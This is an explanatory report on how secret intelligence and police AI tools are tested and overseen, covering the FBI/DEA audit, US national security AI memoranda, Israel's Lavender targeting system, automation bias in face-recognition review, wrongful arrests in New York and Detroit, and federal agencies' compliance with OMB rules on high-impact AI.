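Intelligence agencies use AI to sort messages, search images and pick out people for closer attention, but they usually keep the tools, the data and the errors secret. A university team can't test a secret tool, and a records request will rarely produce its results. By contrast, outsiders found many of the known errors in police tools. For example, two research teams tested Essex Police's cameras, and reporters obtained Avon and Somerset's performance scores through records requests.

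Agencies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. A spy who knew what kind of message a tool overlooks could write messages of that kind. But secrecy also hides errors from the people they harm. A defendant may be able to challenge a face match in court, while someone an agency watches or bars from the country because of a mistaken score may never learn that the score exists. A lack of complaints is therefore almost no evidence that a secret tool is accurate.

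An intelligence agency may never learn whether an AI tool's results were right. Suppose a tool searches ten million messages and passes 1,000 to analysts, who find 50 of them useful. Some of the other 950 may matter in ways that nobody will recognise for years. Missed messages are even harder to count. If the tool overlooked 100 important ones, they would make up about one in 100,000 of the messages it discarded, and an analyst who read 10,000 of those at random would have about a 10% chance of finding any.

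A more practical test is to run the tool on closed investigations and check whether it finds the documents that turned out to matter. This test still favours the kinds of evidence that people had already found without the tool.

### Who can check a secret tool

An agency's own evaluators have the most access, including to the raw data and to records of what analysts did with each result, but their tests are not independent.

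Inspectors general are independent auditors within US government departments. Twelve of them oversee the country's 18 intelligence organisations, and one of the 12 can review programmes across all 18. The law gives that inspector general direct access to all the information they need, however highly classified.

In practice, the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community has much weaker access to records. Its *Semiannual Report* for October 2025 to March 2026 says the office has no technical access of its own to most records outside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies. It often has to get them through staff who may be close to the people under investigation, or even work for them. The office also reported substantive delays in obtaining information during those six months.

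Letting staff choose which alerts and logs to hand over would be a serious problem in an audit of an AI tool, because they could make the tool look better than it is. The report lists five completed projects and 12 under way, and none of the public descriptions mentions testing an AI tool. One project is an inspection of an unnamed sensitive programme, so the office may be testing an AI tool in secret. The office's earlier discussions with Congress about AI at ODNI led to several provisions in the intelligence law for fiscal year 2026.

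Congress's intelligence committees can hold closed hearings and demand reports, but they depend heavily on what agencies tell them. The FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) owed Congress reports on their AI work by June 2023, and neither had sent one by September 2024.

Judges usually see little of the AI tools that intelligence agencies use. When the US government asks a court to approve secret surveillance, the judge normally hears only the government's side. If a tool's output forms part of the case against someone, the judge can't tell how much weight to give that output without knowing how often the tool is wrong.

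### The 2024 audit of the FBI and DEA

In December 2022 Congress passed a law to speed up the use of AI in intelligence work and told inspectors general to audit the results. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the DEA's and FBI's Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers the DEA's small intelligence office and the FBI. The auditors examined compliance with the law and obstacles to adopting AI. They did not measure the accuracy of any tool, but they learned through interviews why the FBI found testing so difficult.

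Lack of money was one obstacle. The FBI had no research and development budget, and staff said it was hard to justify spending limited funds on unproven technology when operations needed the money. An FBI official said other intelligence agencies had such budgets. The FBI had asked ODNI to fund some projects, but could not rely on getting the funding.

The FBI also relied on commercial products, and suppliers can build AI into these without telling the buyer. The FBI can be sure of finding it only if it receives a list of the software's components, which suppliers rarely provide. Staff might therefore unknowingly use AI that the FBI hasn't reviewed. One official was also concerned that suppliers don't have to get the AI in their products independently tested. The FBI had a partnership with NIST to test some face recognition software, but few other kinds of tool have a comparable testing programme.

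The FBI also struggled to hire people who could do the testing, a problem that a testing budget alone would not have solved. Private companies pay more, many skilled applicants fail the background checks, and staff who are not agents have fewer chances of promotion. The FBI told ODNI that it lacked technical understanding of generative AI and deep learning as they related to its mission.

The FBI's main internal check was its AI Ethics Council. Teams described a proposed use, its benefits and risks, and how they planned to monitor it. The council then voted on whether the use met ethical requirements. Between January 2022 and July 2024, the council approved 20 uses after an average of 40 days. Another 17 were still waiting after an average of 173 days. The council had paused all but urgent reviews because government rules were changing.

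The auditors treated the backlog as a possible barrier to adoption, which is fair if useful tools were going unused. But a faster vote would not have produced better evidence of accuracy, because a team can describe a tool's risks on a form without having measured its errors.

The DEA's intelligence office used only one AI tool, which sorts and summarises publicly available foreign reporting about drugs. Another intelligence agency had developed and vetted it. Sharing tools saves a small office money, but the other agency's tests may not have covered what the DEA needs.

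In five recommendations, the inspector general advised both agencies to finish assessing where AI could help them and to send Congress their overdue reports. The FBI was also advised to let research officials use a more flexible kind of agreement for buying prototypes, or explain why it can't. None of the five called for accuracy tests or funding for them, probably because the law that required the audit was mainly about adopting AI faster. In an earlier report quoted by MeriTalk, the same inspector general had warned of "a lack of robust and verifiable measurement methods for risk and trustworthiness".

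The FBI's entries in the Justice Department's public AI inventory more than doubled to 50 in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn’t keeping up*. Some of the increase may come from better record-keeping, because the FBI was still compiling its first full inventory when the auditors finished their work. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* reports that the department listed 188 active uses in all but withheld some information. The inventory can't show whether the FBI now tests its tools more thoroughly.

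### The exemption for national security systems

Civilian federal rules require agencies to test their riskiest AI before using it but exempt national security systems, which include those that involve intelligence activities or hold classified information. The exemption depends on the system rather than on how much harm an error could do, so the FBI could face different requirements for the same face-matching software in a robbery case and in a spy investigation. The FBI's own ethics council originally exempted these systems too, but the bureau ended that exemption because it expected a new national policy.

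President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), known as NSM-25, on 24 October 2024. A framework issued with it banned some uses of AI. For other high-impact uses, it required agencies to assess the risks and test the system in realistic conditions, although senior officials could waive these requirements. The framework brought national security systems closer to the civilian rules, but the agencies were still largely checking themselves.

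President Trump cancelled the policy on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. Officials had 90 days to write a new policy for AI in national security systems, which had to be consistent with the civilian rules as far as appropriate. Agencies had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and validation.

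Those deadlines fell in early September and early October. Even if officials met them, the public may not see the testing methods, because the memorandum calls for publication only "where appropriate". The old framework ended three months before its replacement was due, so agencies had to rely on their own policies until then. The FBI, for example, could have kept sending its national security tools to the ethics council, but the policy that had prompted it to start no longer applied.

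The new memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially change a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would make it harder for a supplier to replace a model after an agency has tested it, as can happen with many AI services. The memorandum also calls for a test range for national security AI, if Congress funds it.

Experts disagree about how much has changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from governance to speed. The privacy group EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum only pays lip service to civil liberties. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the memorandum and an executive order from the same week as a more cautious turn by an administration that had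 given AI companies a fairly free hand.

*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* contains separate assessments by two former officials. Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, saw "more continuity than change" but doubted that people would trust the Trump White House to carry out the policy. Vinh Nguyen, who was responsible for AI governance at the National Security Agency, wrote that the government was bringing testing in-house and building its own means of evaluation, including independent evaluation.

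The published memorandum requires "rigorous" testing, but it doesn't require the testers to be independent of the agency using the tool. Nguyen wants Congress to write the main safeguards into law and pay for independent evaluation. A law would also be harder than a memorandum for the next president to cancel.

### Two accounts of Lavender

Insiders have described both a test of Lavender, a secret Israeli tool, and what followed. Such accounts are rare, and the Israeli army disputes much of this one.

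*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), written for the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call, reports the testimony of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the army used the AI tool Lavender in Gaza to mark suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential bombing targets. The tool marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male.

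According to the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026), Lavender gives everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. The software starts with a few confirmed militants and looks for people who resemble them in data such as phone locations, messages and family ties. Everyone above a chosen threshold becomes a potential target. This method needs examples of militants but no list of confirmed civilians, so no one can tell from the training data alone how often the software flags a civilian. Woodcock and Rehak rely partly on journalists' reporting, and officers' published testimony did not explain what data Lavender learned from.

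Abraham reports that intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that it had identified their affiliation with Hamas correctly in 90% of cases. The army then approved sweeping use of Lavender, previously only an auxiliary tool, about two weeks into the war. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), based on accounts from the same six officers, reports that Unit 8200, the intelligence unit that had developed Lavender, carried out the check.

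In a statement to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It said Lavender was "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources. In a longer explanation, updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says that no one can be treated as a target solely because they appear in the database. It says an analyst must examine the intelligence independently, an authorised officer must approve the target, and a commander decides whether to strike.

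Both accounts could be partly true, because the army mainly describes what its procedures require and the officers describe what they say happened. They conflict more directly over whether Lavender makes predictions. But even if Lavender is only a database of suspected militants, some of the people in it may not be militants. The army says it verifies the data but has not published an error rate.

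The officers' account is detailed, but their anonymity makes it hard to check, and Fortune (2024) could not verify it. A documentary released in September 2026 draws on 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). More witnesses make the account more credible, but the film is not fully independent confirmation because Abraham also co-directed it. Opinio Juris' legal commentary *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

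An investigator with access to the army's records could settle much of this by comparing Lavender's output with the list of people the army struck. The records should also show what other evidence the analysts examined before each strike, and when.

### What the sample check could and could not establish

If the officers' account is right, the army measured Lavender's errors before relying on it widely, which is more than many police forces have done with their tools. The reported 90% "accuracy" is the tool's positive predictive value, the share of its selections that are correct, and a random sample is a sound way to estimate it. With a sample of 300, the true figure would probably be between 87% and 93%. A list of 37,000 people would then include about 2,500 to 5,000 who were wrongly marked.

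This estimate applies only to the list the staff sampled. The Guardian quotes one officer as saying that the number of targets kept changing because "it depends on where you set the bar". Suppose the sample came from a list of 20,000 people, 90% of them correctly marked. If commanders then lowered the threshold and added 17,000 weaker matches, of which 60% were correct, the share of correct entries would fall to 76%, and about 8,800 people would be on the list by mistake. Unit 8200 would have needed a new sample after each change to the threshold or the software.

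Lavender's measured accuracy depends just as much on what counts as a correct match. The officers said the check measured affiliation with Hamas, which also governed Gaza and employed civilians. One of them said that when the army used a broader definition, Lavender picked out police officers and civil defence workers. Counting such people as correct matches in the sample would make the tool look accurate without showing that the people it selected were fighters.

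Before the war, US and Israeli estimates put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 people. If all 37,000 people on Lavender's list were supposed to belong to that wing, at least 19% to 32% of the identifications would be wrong. But the list also covered Islamic Jihad, and the estimates were rough, so this comparison doesn't disprove the 90% figure. It does suggest that an outside evaluator should ask exactly whom the staff counted as a correct identification.

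The staff also needed a reliable way to find out who belonged to Hamas. If they looked people up in the same intelligence files that Lavender used, a mistake in a file could make a wrong match seem right. Evaluators could reduce this risk by having analysts judge each person from separate sources, without seeing Lavender's score. It isn't clear from the published accounts whether Unit 8200 did this.

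The check also could not show how much harm the strikes would do. In an opinion article, *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that more precise targeting can lead to more killing if it makes many more attacks possible. A tool with a 5% error rate makes 1,850 mistakes on 37,000 people, while slower methods with a 20% error rate make 200 mistakes on 1,000 people.

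The strikes also endanger people near the target. Two of the officers said that early in the war they were allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant. The army says it assesses the expected harm to civilians separately for each strike. If the officers are right, a 10% error rate would mean ten wrongly chosen targets in 100 such strikes, but even the lower limit would have allowed up to 1,500 civilian deaths across those 100 strikes.

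## Whether human review catches the errors

Agencies often answer doubts about a tool's accuracy by saying that a person makes the final decision. After the laboratory test found bias in the photo archive's software, the Home Office wrote that "established training, processes and operational practices" protected the public from it. The New York Police Department (NYPD) says it does not make arrests based only on a face match, according to Particle.news' *City Watchdog Urged to Probe NYPD Facial Recognition After Wrongful Arrest*.

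### What a reviewer needs

To catch an error, a reviewer must first be able to see it. A guard who searches a bag after a scanner's alarm finds out at once whether it contains a gun, but an officer who reads a risk score of 87 can't tell that it should have been 40. Face matches fall between the two, because a scar or the shape of an ear may rule out a candidate in a sharp picture but not in a blurred one.

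Reviewers also need information that the tool did not use, such as a suspect's alibi. In the West Midlands case, Copilot invented a football match, and nobody checked it against a list of past fixtures.

Police probably have enough time to compare faces carefully. At five minutes per search, checking the 25,000 searches run on the British archive every month would take about 2,100 hours, roughly the full-time work of 14 people nationwide. Looking for other evidence takes much longer, so a busy detective is more likely to skip it.

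Finally, the reviewer must be free to disagree. An operator who has to write a justification for rejecting a match, but not for accepting one, has a reason to accept it.

Agencies often rely on several checks in a row, but these add little if each reviewer defers to the one before. Suppose an operator accepts 10% of wrong candidates and passes them to a detective, who also accepts 10% of the wrong ones. If the two judge independently, 10 of every 1,000 wrong candidates pass both checks, compared with 100 if the detective accepts whatever the operator approved. Real cases probably fall between these extremes, because the detective usually sees the same photographs and knows what the operator concluded.

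### Choosing a face from a candidate list

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on the operator's task in a system that screens passport applications for identity fraud. Participants compared a photograph with the most similar faces the software had found in a large passport database, then decided whether any of them showed the same person. They were wrong more than 50% of the time when the photograph showed an adult and more than 60% when it showed a child.

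In a second experiment, passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners scored 20 percentage points higher than both groups. Practice alone therefore seems to help little. The examiners' training probably helped, but their employers may also have chosen people who were already good with faces.

Given these results, a laboratory score for the software is a poor guide to the accuracy of the whole process. If the software puts the right person on the list 99% of the time, but the reviewer picks correctly only half the time, police will identify the right person in about half of their searches. Police operators may do better than the participants if they have more time, or worse if their pictures come from street cameras.

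More accurate software can also make the reviewer's job harder by making errors rarer. In *Infrequent Identity Mismatches Are Frequently Undetected* (2014), Papesh and Goldinger asked people to decide whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Participants missed a larger share of the mismatches when 10% of the pairs showed different people than when 50% did. Letting them take a second look did not remove the effect.

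Officers working with London's live facial recognition cameras saw few false alerts in 2024–25, about one in 200. Better software should reduce the total number of mistakes, but an agency cannot assume that its staff will catch the same share of those that remain.

### How the software's answer changes the reviewer's

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) studied how an earlier judgement influences people comparing faces in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*. They asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some volunteers saw a label reporting that a computer or another person had already judged the two faces to be the same person or different people. Others saw no label.

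The labels moved the volunteers' ratings by a full step on the response scale. A label from a computer had about as much influence as one from a person, although the volunteers said they trusted identification by a person less.

The volunteers kept looking at the faces, and they distinguished true matches from false ones as well with labels as without them. The labels changed how much similarity they required before calling a pair a match, so a "same person" label made them readier to accept both true and false matches. Telling reviewers to pay more attention may therefore not help much. In an archive search, every candidate comes with something like this label, because the software has already selected it as a possible match.

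People can add a lot when they judge the faces before seeing the software's answer. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018), forensic examiners and other participants judged 20 difficult pairs of faces. Averaging one examiner's rating with the best algorithm's score gave more accurate results than averaging two examiners' ratings. The examiners had up to three months, so this is closer to the best that human review can achieve than to routine police work.

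*'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested Dutch police officers with a realistic mock system for predictive policing. The officers trusted and followed its recommendations when these agreed with their own professional judgement, and explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. Officers like these are unlikely to catch an error that fits what they already believe, though they might well overrule a tool that contradicts their experience.

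In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn reported a larger experiment on national security decisions. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft and gave some of them advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly too reluctant to use its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, but this levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

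A short introduction to AI could therefore make staff trust it more without making them better at spotting its errors. The experiment does not show this directly, because it compared people who already differed in knowledge. Its participants were also members of the public, who may behave differently from trained analysts.

### What British inspectors found

According to Bot Mutiny, the police inspectorate reported in November 2026 that some investigators had acted on a possible match from an archive search without first looking for enough other evidence. Those who thought a match was itself evidence had no reason to look for more. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate investigative action.

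Some users searched with blurred pictures, which hide details that both the software and the operator need. Others uploaded images with several faces. The software might then search for a bystander instead of the suspect, and an operator who compared the bystander's face with the result would correctly confirm that they matched. A second operator would also miss the error unless someone went back to the footage.

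The phrases "some investigators" and "a small number of cases" are too vague to give an error rate, but even a low rate would affect many people. Figures that CaraComp attributes to the inspectorate imply that about 216,000 searches returned a possible match in the year to March 2026. If officers acted wrongly on one in 1,000 of these, there would be about 216 such cases a year. CaraComp also says that police do not always log their searches, so it may be impossible to find all such cases afterwards.

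The Scottish figures suggest that operators reject most candidates, but do not measure how many accepted matches were wrong. A force could find out by slipping test searches with known answers into its operators' normal work.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) found that police complied better with data protection rules when using live facial recognition than when searching archives, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. The ICO asked forces to improve training, record-keeping and senior oversight. Archive searches usually leave more time for checks, but they take place in an office. Live deployments attract observers and journalists, which may explain the better compliance.

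Pete Fussey of the University of Southampton, a former police adviser on facial recognition, said the law requires meaningful human scrutiny of AI systems. Responding to the report, Ben Russell, the police chiefs' lead on the technology, said police were committed to using it ethically and proportionately.

### New York's missing reviews

In New York, an officer sends a picture of an unknown suspect to the NYPD's Facial Identification Section, which compares it with the department's own photographs. The Legal Aid Society, which represents people who can't afford a lawyer, wrote in a letter (2025) that this collection allegedly contains only arrest and parole photographs. Department policy requires a second member of the team to look at a match and a supervisor to approve it before detectives receive it.

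The city's Department of Investigation reported on 17 November 2026 that these reviews did not always happen. CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026) reports that the NYPD's Facial Identification Section carried out about 26,000 face analyses in 2025. It also reports that about a third of searches by the NYPD's Intelligence Division lacked the required supervisor's review.

The number of unreviewed searches is unclear. CaraComp puts it at about 8,700, a third of 26,000, but this would be right only if the Intelligence Division had run all 26,000 searches. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) attributes them all to that division, which contradicts the company's other account. If the Facial Identification Section ran most of them, the true number could be far below 8,700.

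A match without a review may still be correct, and a supervisor may sign off on a match without looking closely. The city could learn how much the reviews achieve by counting how often supervisors reject a match. If they almost never do, either the analysts are very accurate or the supervisors are approving whatever they receive. Having a specialist recheck a sample of approved matches would show which.

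Investigators also broke department policy by searching with publicly available photographs of well-known people in place of photographs of the suspects. Clare Garvie of Georgetown University described an earlier example in *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2019). In 2017, New York detectives thought a man suspected of stealing beer looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so they searched with Harrelson's photograph, and the search led to an arrest. A reviewer who compares the candidate with a picture like this is checking for a resemblance to the actor rather than to the suspect.

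The investigators found that the NYPD largely complied with the city's law on disclosing surveillance technology, but had gaps in its training, oversight and record-keeping for face recognition. They made 17 recommendations. The department said it was reviewing the report, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*.

### The arrest of Trevis Williams

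New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 over a public lewdness incident in Manhattan. The suspect was about 5 feet 6 inches tall, but Williams is 6 feet 2. The New York Times reported in August that police had searched with a security camera image and received six possible matches. The victim then picked Williams out of a photo line-up.

| Check | What could have stopped the case | What happened |
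|---|---|---|
| Comparison of the faces | Differences between Williams and the man on camera | Police kept him as a possible match |
| Detectives' enquiries | The eight-inch difference in height, or evidence of where he was | Police arrested him anyway |
| Photo line-up | The victim's memory of the man | The victim chose Williams |
| Prosecutors' review | Defence evidence that he was nowhere near the scene | The case continued, according to his lawyer |

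Williams spent two days in custody. Prosecutors did not drop the case when his lawyer, Diane Akerman of the Legal Aid Society, told them the defence had evidence placing him elsewhere. The charges ended in July, after phone data indicated he had been somewhere else. He told reporters he still thought about possibly having to register as a sex offender.

His height was the clearest warning, but someone comparing two pictures of faces could not have seen it, so a supervisor's approval of the match might have made no difference. The detectives had the information they needed, which is why it matters that they look beyond the photographs.

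The line-up depended on the same resemblance as the search, so it was not independent confirmation, although it probably seemed to be. If police place the software's lookalike among photographs of people who look less like the suspect, even an honest and careful witness may well choose the wrong man. Because the NYPD also had a witness, it could truthfully say that it had not arrested Williams on a face match alone.

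### How many wrongful arrests are known

The Legal Aid Society says it has seen seven wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in New York over five years, including Williams's. CaraComp reports that the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, has counted at least seven confirmed misidentifications, six of them involving Black people. The Innocence Project's list includes people arrested in Detroit, so these are not the same seven cases.

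Both figures are minimums, because the Legal Aid Society mostly learns about its own clients, and a defendant may never find out that an investigation began with a face search. Some innocent people may also plead guilty to get out of jail or avoid a longer sentence. Williams could use his phone data to show where he had been, but someone at home alone with their phone off would have found that much harder.

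Turning these counts into an error rate requires knowing how many arrests followed a face match. The number of searches is the wrong denominator because most searches never lead to an arrest. Seven known cases in five years could mean that wrongful arrests are rare in New York or that few of them come to light.

The Washington Post (2025) found that 15 of 23 US police departments with detailed records had arrested people after a facial recognition match without independent evidence linking them to the crime. The Post knew of at least eight wrongful arrests nationwide at the time. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, cites the investigation as a reason to ban the technology and writes that officers "routinely" ignore the rules on investigating a match first. The Post's figures show that many departments made such arrests, but not how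 often each did.

### Detroit's corroboration rule

Detroit has a stricter rule because of the earlier wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in January 2020. A search using a grainy image of a watch thief had returned his old driving licence photograph. Police showed a photo line-up to a security contractor who had watched the shop's footage but had not witnessed the theft in person, and the contractor picked him. Williams sued, and the city settled in June 2024.

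Under the settlement, Detroit police may not arrest someone based only on a face match, or on a match followed directly by a photo line-up. They must have independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime before putting them in a line-up. A similar rule in New York would have required detectives to find such evidence about Trevis Williams before showing his photograph to the victim.

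How well the rule works depends on what police accept as corroboration. Suppose the software gives detectives 100 false matches, all of them innocent people. If the extra evidence fits one innocent person in ten, such as living near the scene, about ten of them would remain suspects. Phone records placing someone at the scene at the right minute would fit hardly any of them. A description of the suspect's hair or skin colour adds almost nothing, because the software has already selected people who look like the suspect.

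The rule may also force police to let a guilty person go in cases where a true match is the only evidence. It does not prevent every harm from a false match, since officers can still question or investigate someone who looks like a suspect.

The settlement also requires training on the risks of face recognition, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and an audit of cases since 2017 in which police used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant. The auditors could compare the evidence in those files with the new standard to find out how many earlier arrests relied only on a match and a line-up.

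## Rules on testing before use

Detroit's settlement mainly controls what police do once they have a face match. Other rules apply earlier, when an agency decides whether to start using a tool. The table compares these earlier rules in the US government, the UK and the European Union, including some not yet in force.

| | US federal agencies (in force) | Police in England and Wales (in force) | Police in England and Wales (proposed) | EU AI Act (high-risk duties from December 2027) |
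|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which tools? | AI that is a principal basis for decisions affecting rights or safety | All tools, under equality law and police guidance | Facial recognition, other biometrics and similar technologies | Listed uses, including face identification and many risk scores |
| Who tests? | The agency | The force, or someone it chooses | An independent tester, not yet defined | Mainly the developer |
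| What must they show? | Results that reflect expected real use | Reasonable steps to check for bias, and tests on the force's own data | No bias by age, gender or race | Accuracy suited to the purpose, against thresholds set in advance |
| Who can waive it? | The agency's chief AI officer | Nobody can waive equality law, but forces can depart from guidance | Not yet stated | A national regulator, for reasons such as public security |
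| What follows failure? | The agency must stop using the tool | A court can rule the use unlawful if someone sues | In extreme cases, a court injunction | Regulators can order withdrawal and fine suppliers |

No column contains a binding maximum error rate. The regimes differ mainly in who runs the test and who can skip it.

### The US rules for high-impact AI

The White House Office of Management and Budget issued *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* on 3 April 2025. The memorandum, known as M-25-21, covers how federal agencies use AI. Its strictest rules are for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects, for example, someone's rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that many police uses are high-impact, including face matching, crime forecasts, risk scores for individuals, weapons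 detection and tracking vehicles over time. It does not bind state or local police.

Before using a high-impact tool, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment covering the tool's purpose, data, expected benefits and possible harm to privacy and civil rights. Once the tool is in use, the agency must monitor it, train its operators and have people oversee it. Where appropriate, the agency must also let people appeal decisions and give feedback.

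Agencies that can't see a supplier's model or data still have to test the service. They can send it queries and check the answers, or give the supplier test data and get the results back. Sending queries is safer, because a supplier that has the test data could train its model on it. The memorandum separately advises agencies to check whether a supplier has done this.

Each agency decides what counts as good enough. It could find that half of a scanner's alarms are false, decide that the scanner is still worth having, and comply fully with the rules. This flexibility is reasonable because a needless bag search does far less harm than a wrongful arrest, but it means that a lot depends on who makes the decision.

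The review process is an internal check rather than an independent evaluation. An independent reviewer must look at the impact assessment, but works for the agency and does not have to test the tool. The reviewer's comments go to the official who accepts the risk. The Office of Management and Budget encourages agencies to give that role to someone accountable for what the tool achieves, and that person has a reason to approve it.

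M-25-21 creates no rights for the public, so someone wrongly detained because of an untested tool probably could not rely on it in court.

The other memorandum, the Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, is about buying AI. According to Digital Government Hub's *Example Automation + AI Policies, Standards + Guidance*, it covers purchasing from market research to closing the contract, and includes directives on monitoring performance and avoiding dependence on one supplier. Contract terms mattered when the disaster agency FEMA ordered an AI tool through an existing contract and then could not require the supplier to test it.

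### Reclassification, pilots and waivers

An agency can skip the minimum practices for a tool if it decides that the tool is not high-impact after all. It must document that the output is not a principal basis for the kind of decision the rules cover. Security agencies often say that people, not software, make their decisions, so a broad reading of this exception could cover most police AI. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, argues that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) avoids the high-risk label by pointing to the person who reviews the output. Froude works for Democracy Forward, a legal group that has used records requests to investigate the department.

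M-25-21 does not support such a broad reading, because a use can be high-impact under its terms whether or not a person oversees the decision. The evidence on human review also suggests that a tool's output can be the main reason for an arrest even when several people approve it, as in Trevis Williams's case. Agencies could support a claim to this exception by publishing how often their staff reject a tool's output.

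A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and certified by the chief AI officer, a senior official every agency must appoint. Where possible, people must be able to choose whether to take part. This is seldom possible in policing. A driver, for example, can't opt out of a licence plate reader. An exempt pilot can still lead to a stop or an arrest.

The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular tool if meeting it would increase risks overall or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must give reasons in writing, renew the waiver every year and report it to the budget office within 30 days. Agencies must normally publish a summary of each waiver, and of each decision that a tool on the presumed list is not high-impact. But the chief AI officer's job includes promoting AI in the agency, which gives the officer a reason to be lenient.

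### Which agencies met the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the minimum practices in place or stop using the tool. They had been working on practices similar to many of these since March 2024, under the Biden administration. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and checked their public AI inventories. Some agencies appear in more than one row of the table.

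| Position in April 2026 | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Said they had complied | Labor, Veterans Affairs, NASA |
| Still had gaps in their published records | State, the Environmental Protection Agency, NASA |
| Changed tools from high-impact to not high-impact | Energy (two), the Environmental Protection Agency (one) |
| Retired high-impact tools or took them out of use | Veterans Affairs (four, some of them only moved back to development), State (one) |
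| Published an inventory without risk levels | The General Services Administration |
| Had identified no high-impact tools | The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Small Business Administration |
| Posted no updated inventory and did not reply | Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services |

Among the agencies that said they had complied, Veterans Affairs had by far the most work to do. It filled in the required fields for 90 high-impact tools, including some that help doctors review colonoscopies. Labor had only one high-impact tool, which removes personal information from documents. NASA also had one and said the proper safeguards were in place, but its inventory showed the independent review was unfinished.

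The Department of Energy's two reclassified tools were versions of Microsoft's Copilot at a national laboratory. Reclassifying them may be correct if staff mainly use them to draft emails. But West Midlands Police used the same family of products to look up facts for an official report, so the risk depends on what staff use the chatbot for.

FedScoop found only one waiver in use, which excused a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. The tool wasn't classified as high-impact, so it didn't need the waiver. Agencies had little reason to seek waivers if they could reclassify a tool or publish nothing, although publishing nothing did not make a tool compliant.

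The inventories show which forms agencies completed, but not how well the tools performed. Homeland Security and Justice run most federal law enforcement, so the missing updates would have covered many of the tools most likely to lead to an arrest.

### Homeland Security and Justice after the deadline

DHS posted its update in July 2026, more than three months late. A partial government shutdown had limited its work for over 50 days by early April, which may explain some of the delay. The department listed more than 50 high-impact uses, some not yet deployed, and had generally completed the risk management sections, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). If it finished that work only in July, then in April it should have suspended the tools already in use. One of them was Mobile Fortify, the face-scanning app that immigration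 agents use.

Some changes left the public with less information. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) downgraded a tool for checking travellers' identities on their phones and deleted the risk information it had published. It gave no reason in the inventory, although M-25-21 normally requires one. DHS explained the downgrade of a visa database with facial recognition by describing the tool as an advanced search function. This leaves open whether officers rely mainly on its matches when they suspect fraud.

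The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) said that the licence plate reader used by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) became operational in September 2025. ICE later moved the tool from deployment back to a pilot and deleted the entries on its safeguards, all of which had been marked "in-progress". When Veterans Affairs moved a tool back to development, staff stopped using it. A pilot can still affect people, so ICE may have removed the requirements while the risk remains.

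ICE also retired its Hurricane Score, which it had used since February 2019 to rate from one to five how likely people were to abscond during their immigration cases. The reason is unclear, but if the deadline prompted the decision, it would count as a success for the new rules.

The DHS rules on AI also gained an exception. A revised directive took effect in September 2026, according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026). It lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in the directive, including its bans on certain uses. One ban covers improper large-scale tracking of people and predictions of their future behaviour. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that the officer can lift a ban indefinitely, without independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices and without notifying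 Congress or the public.

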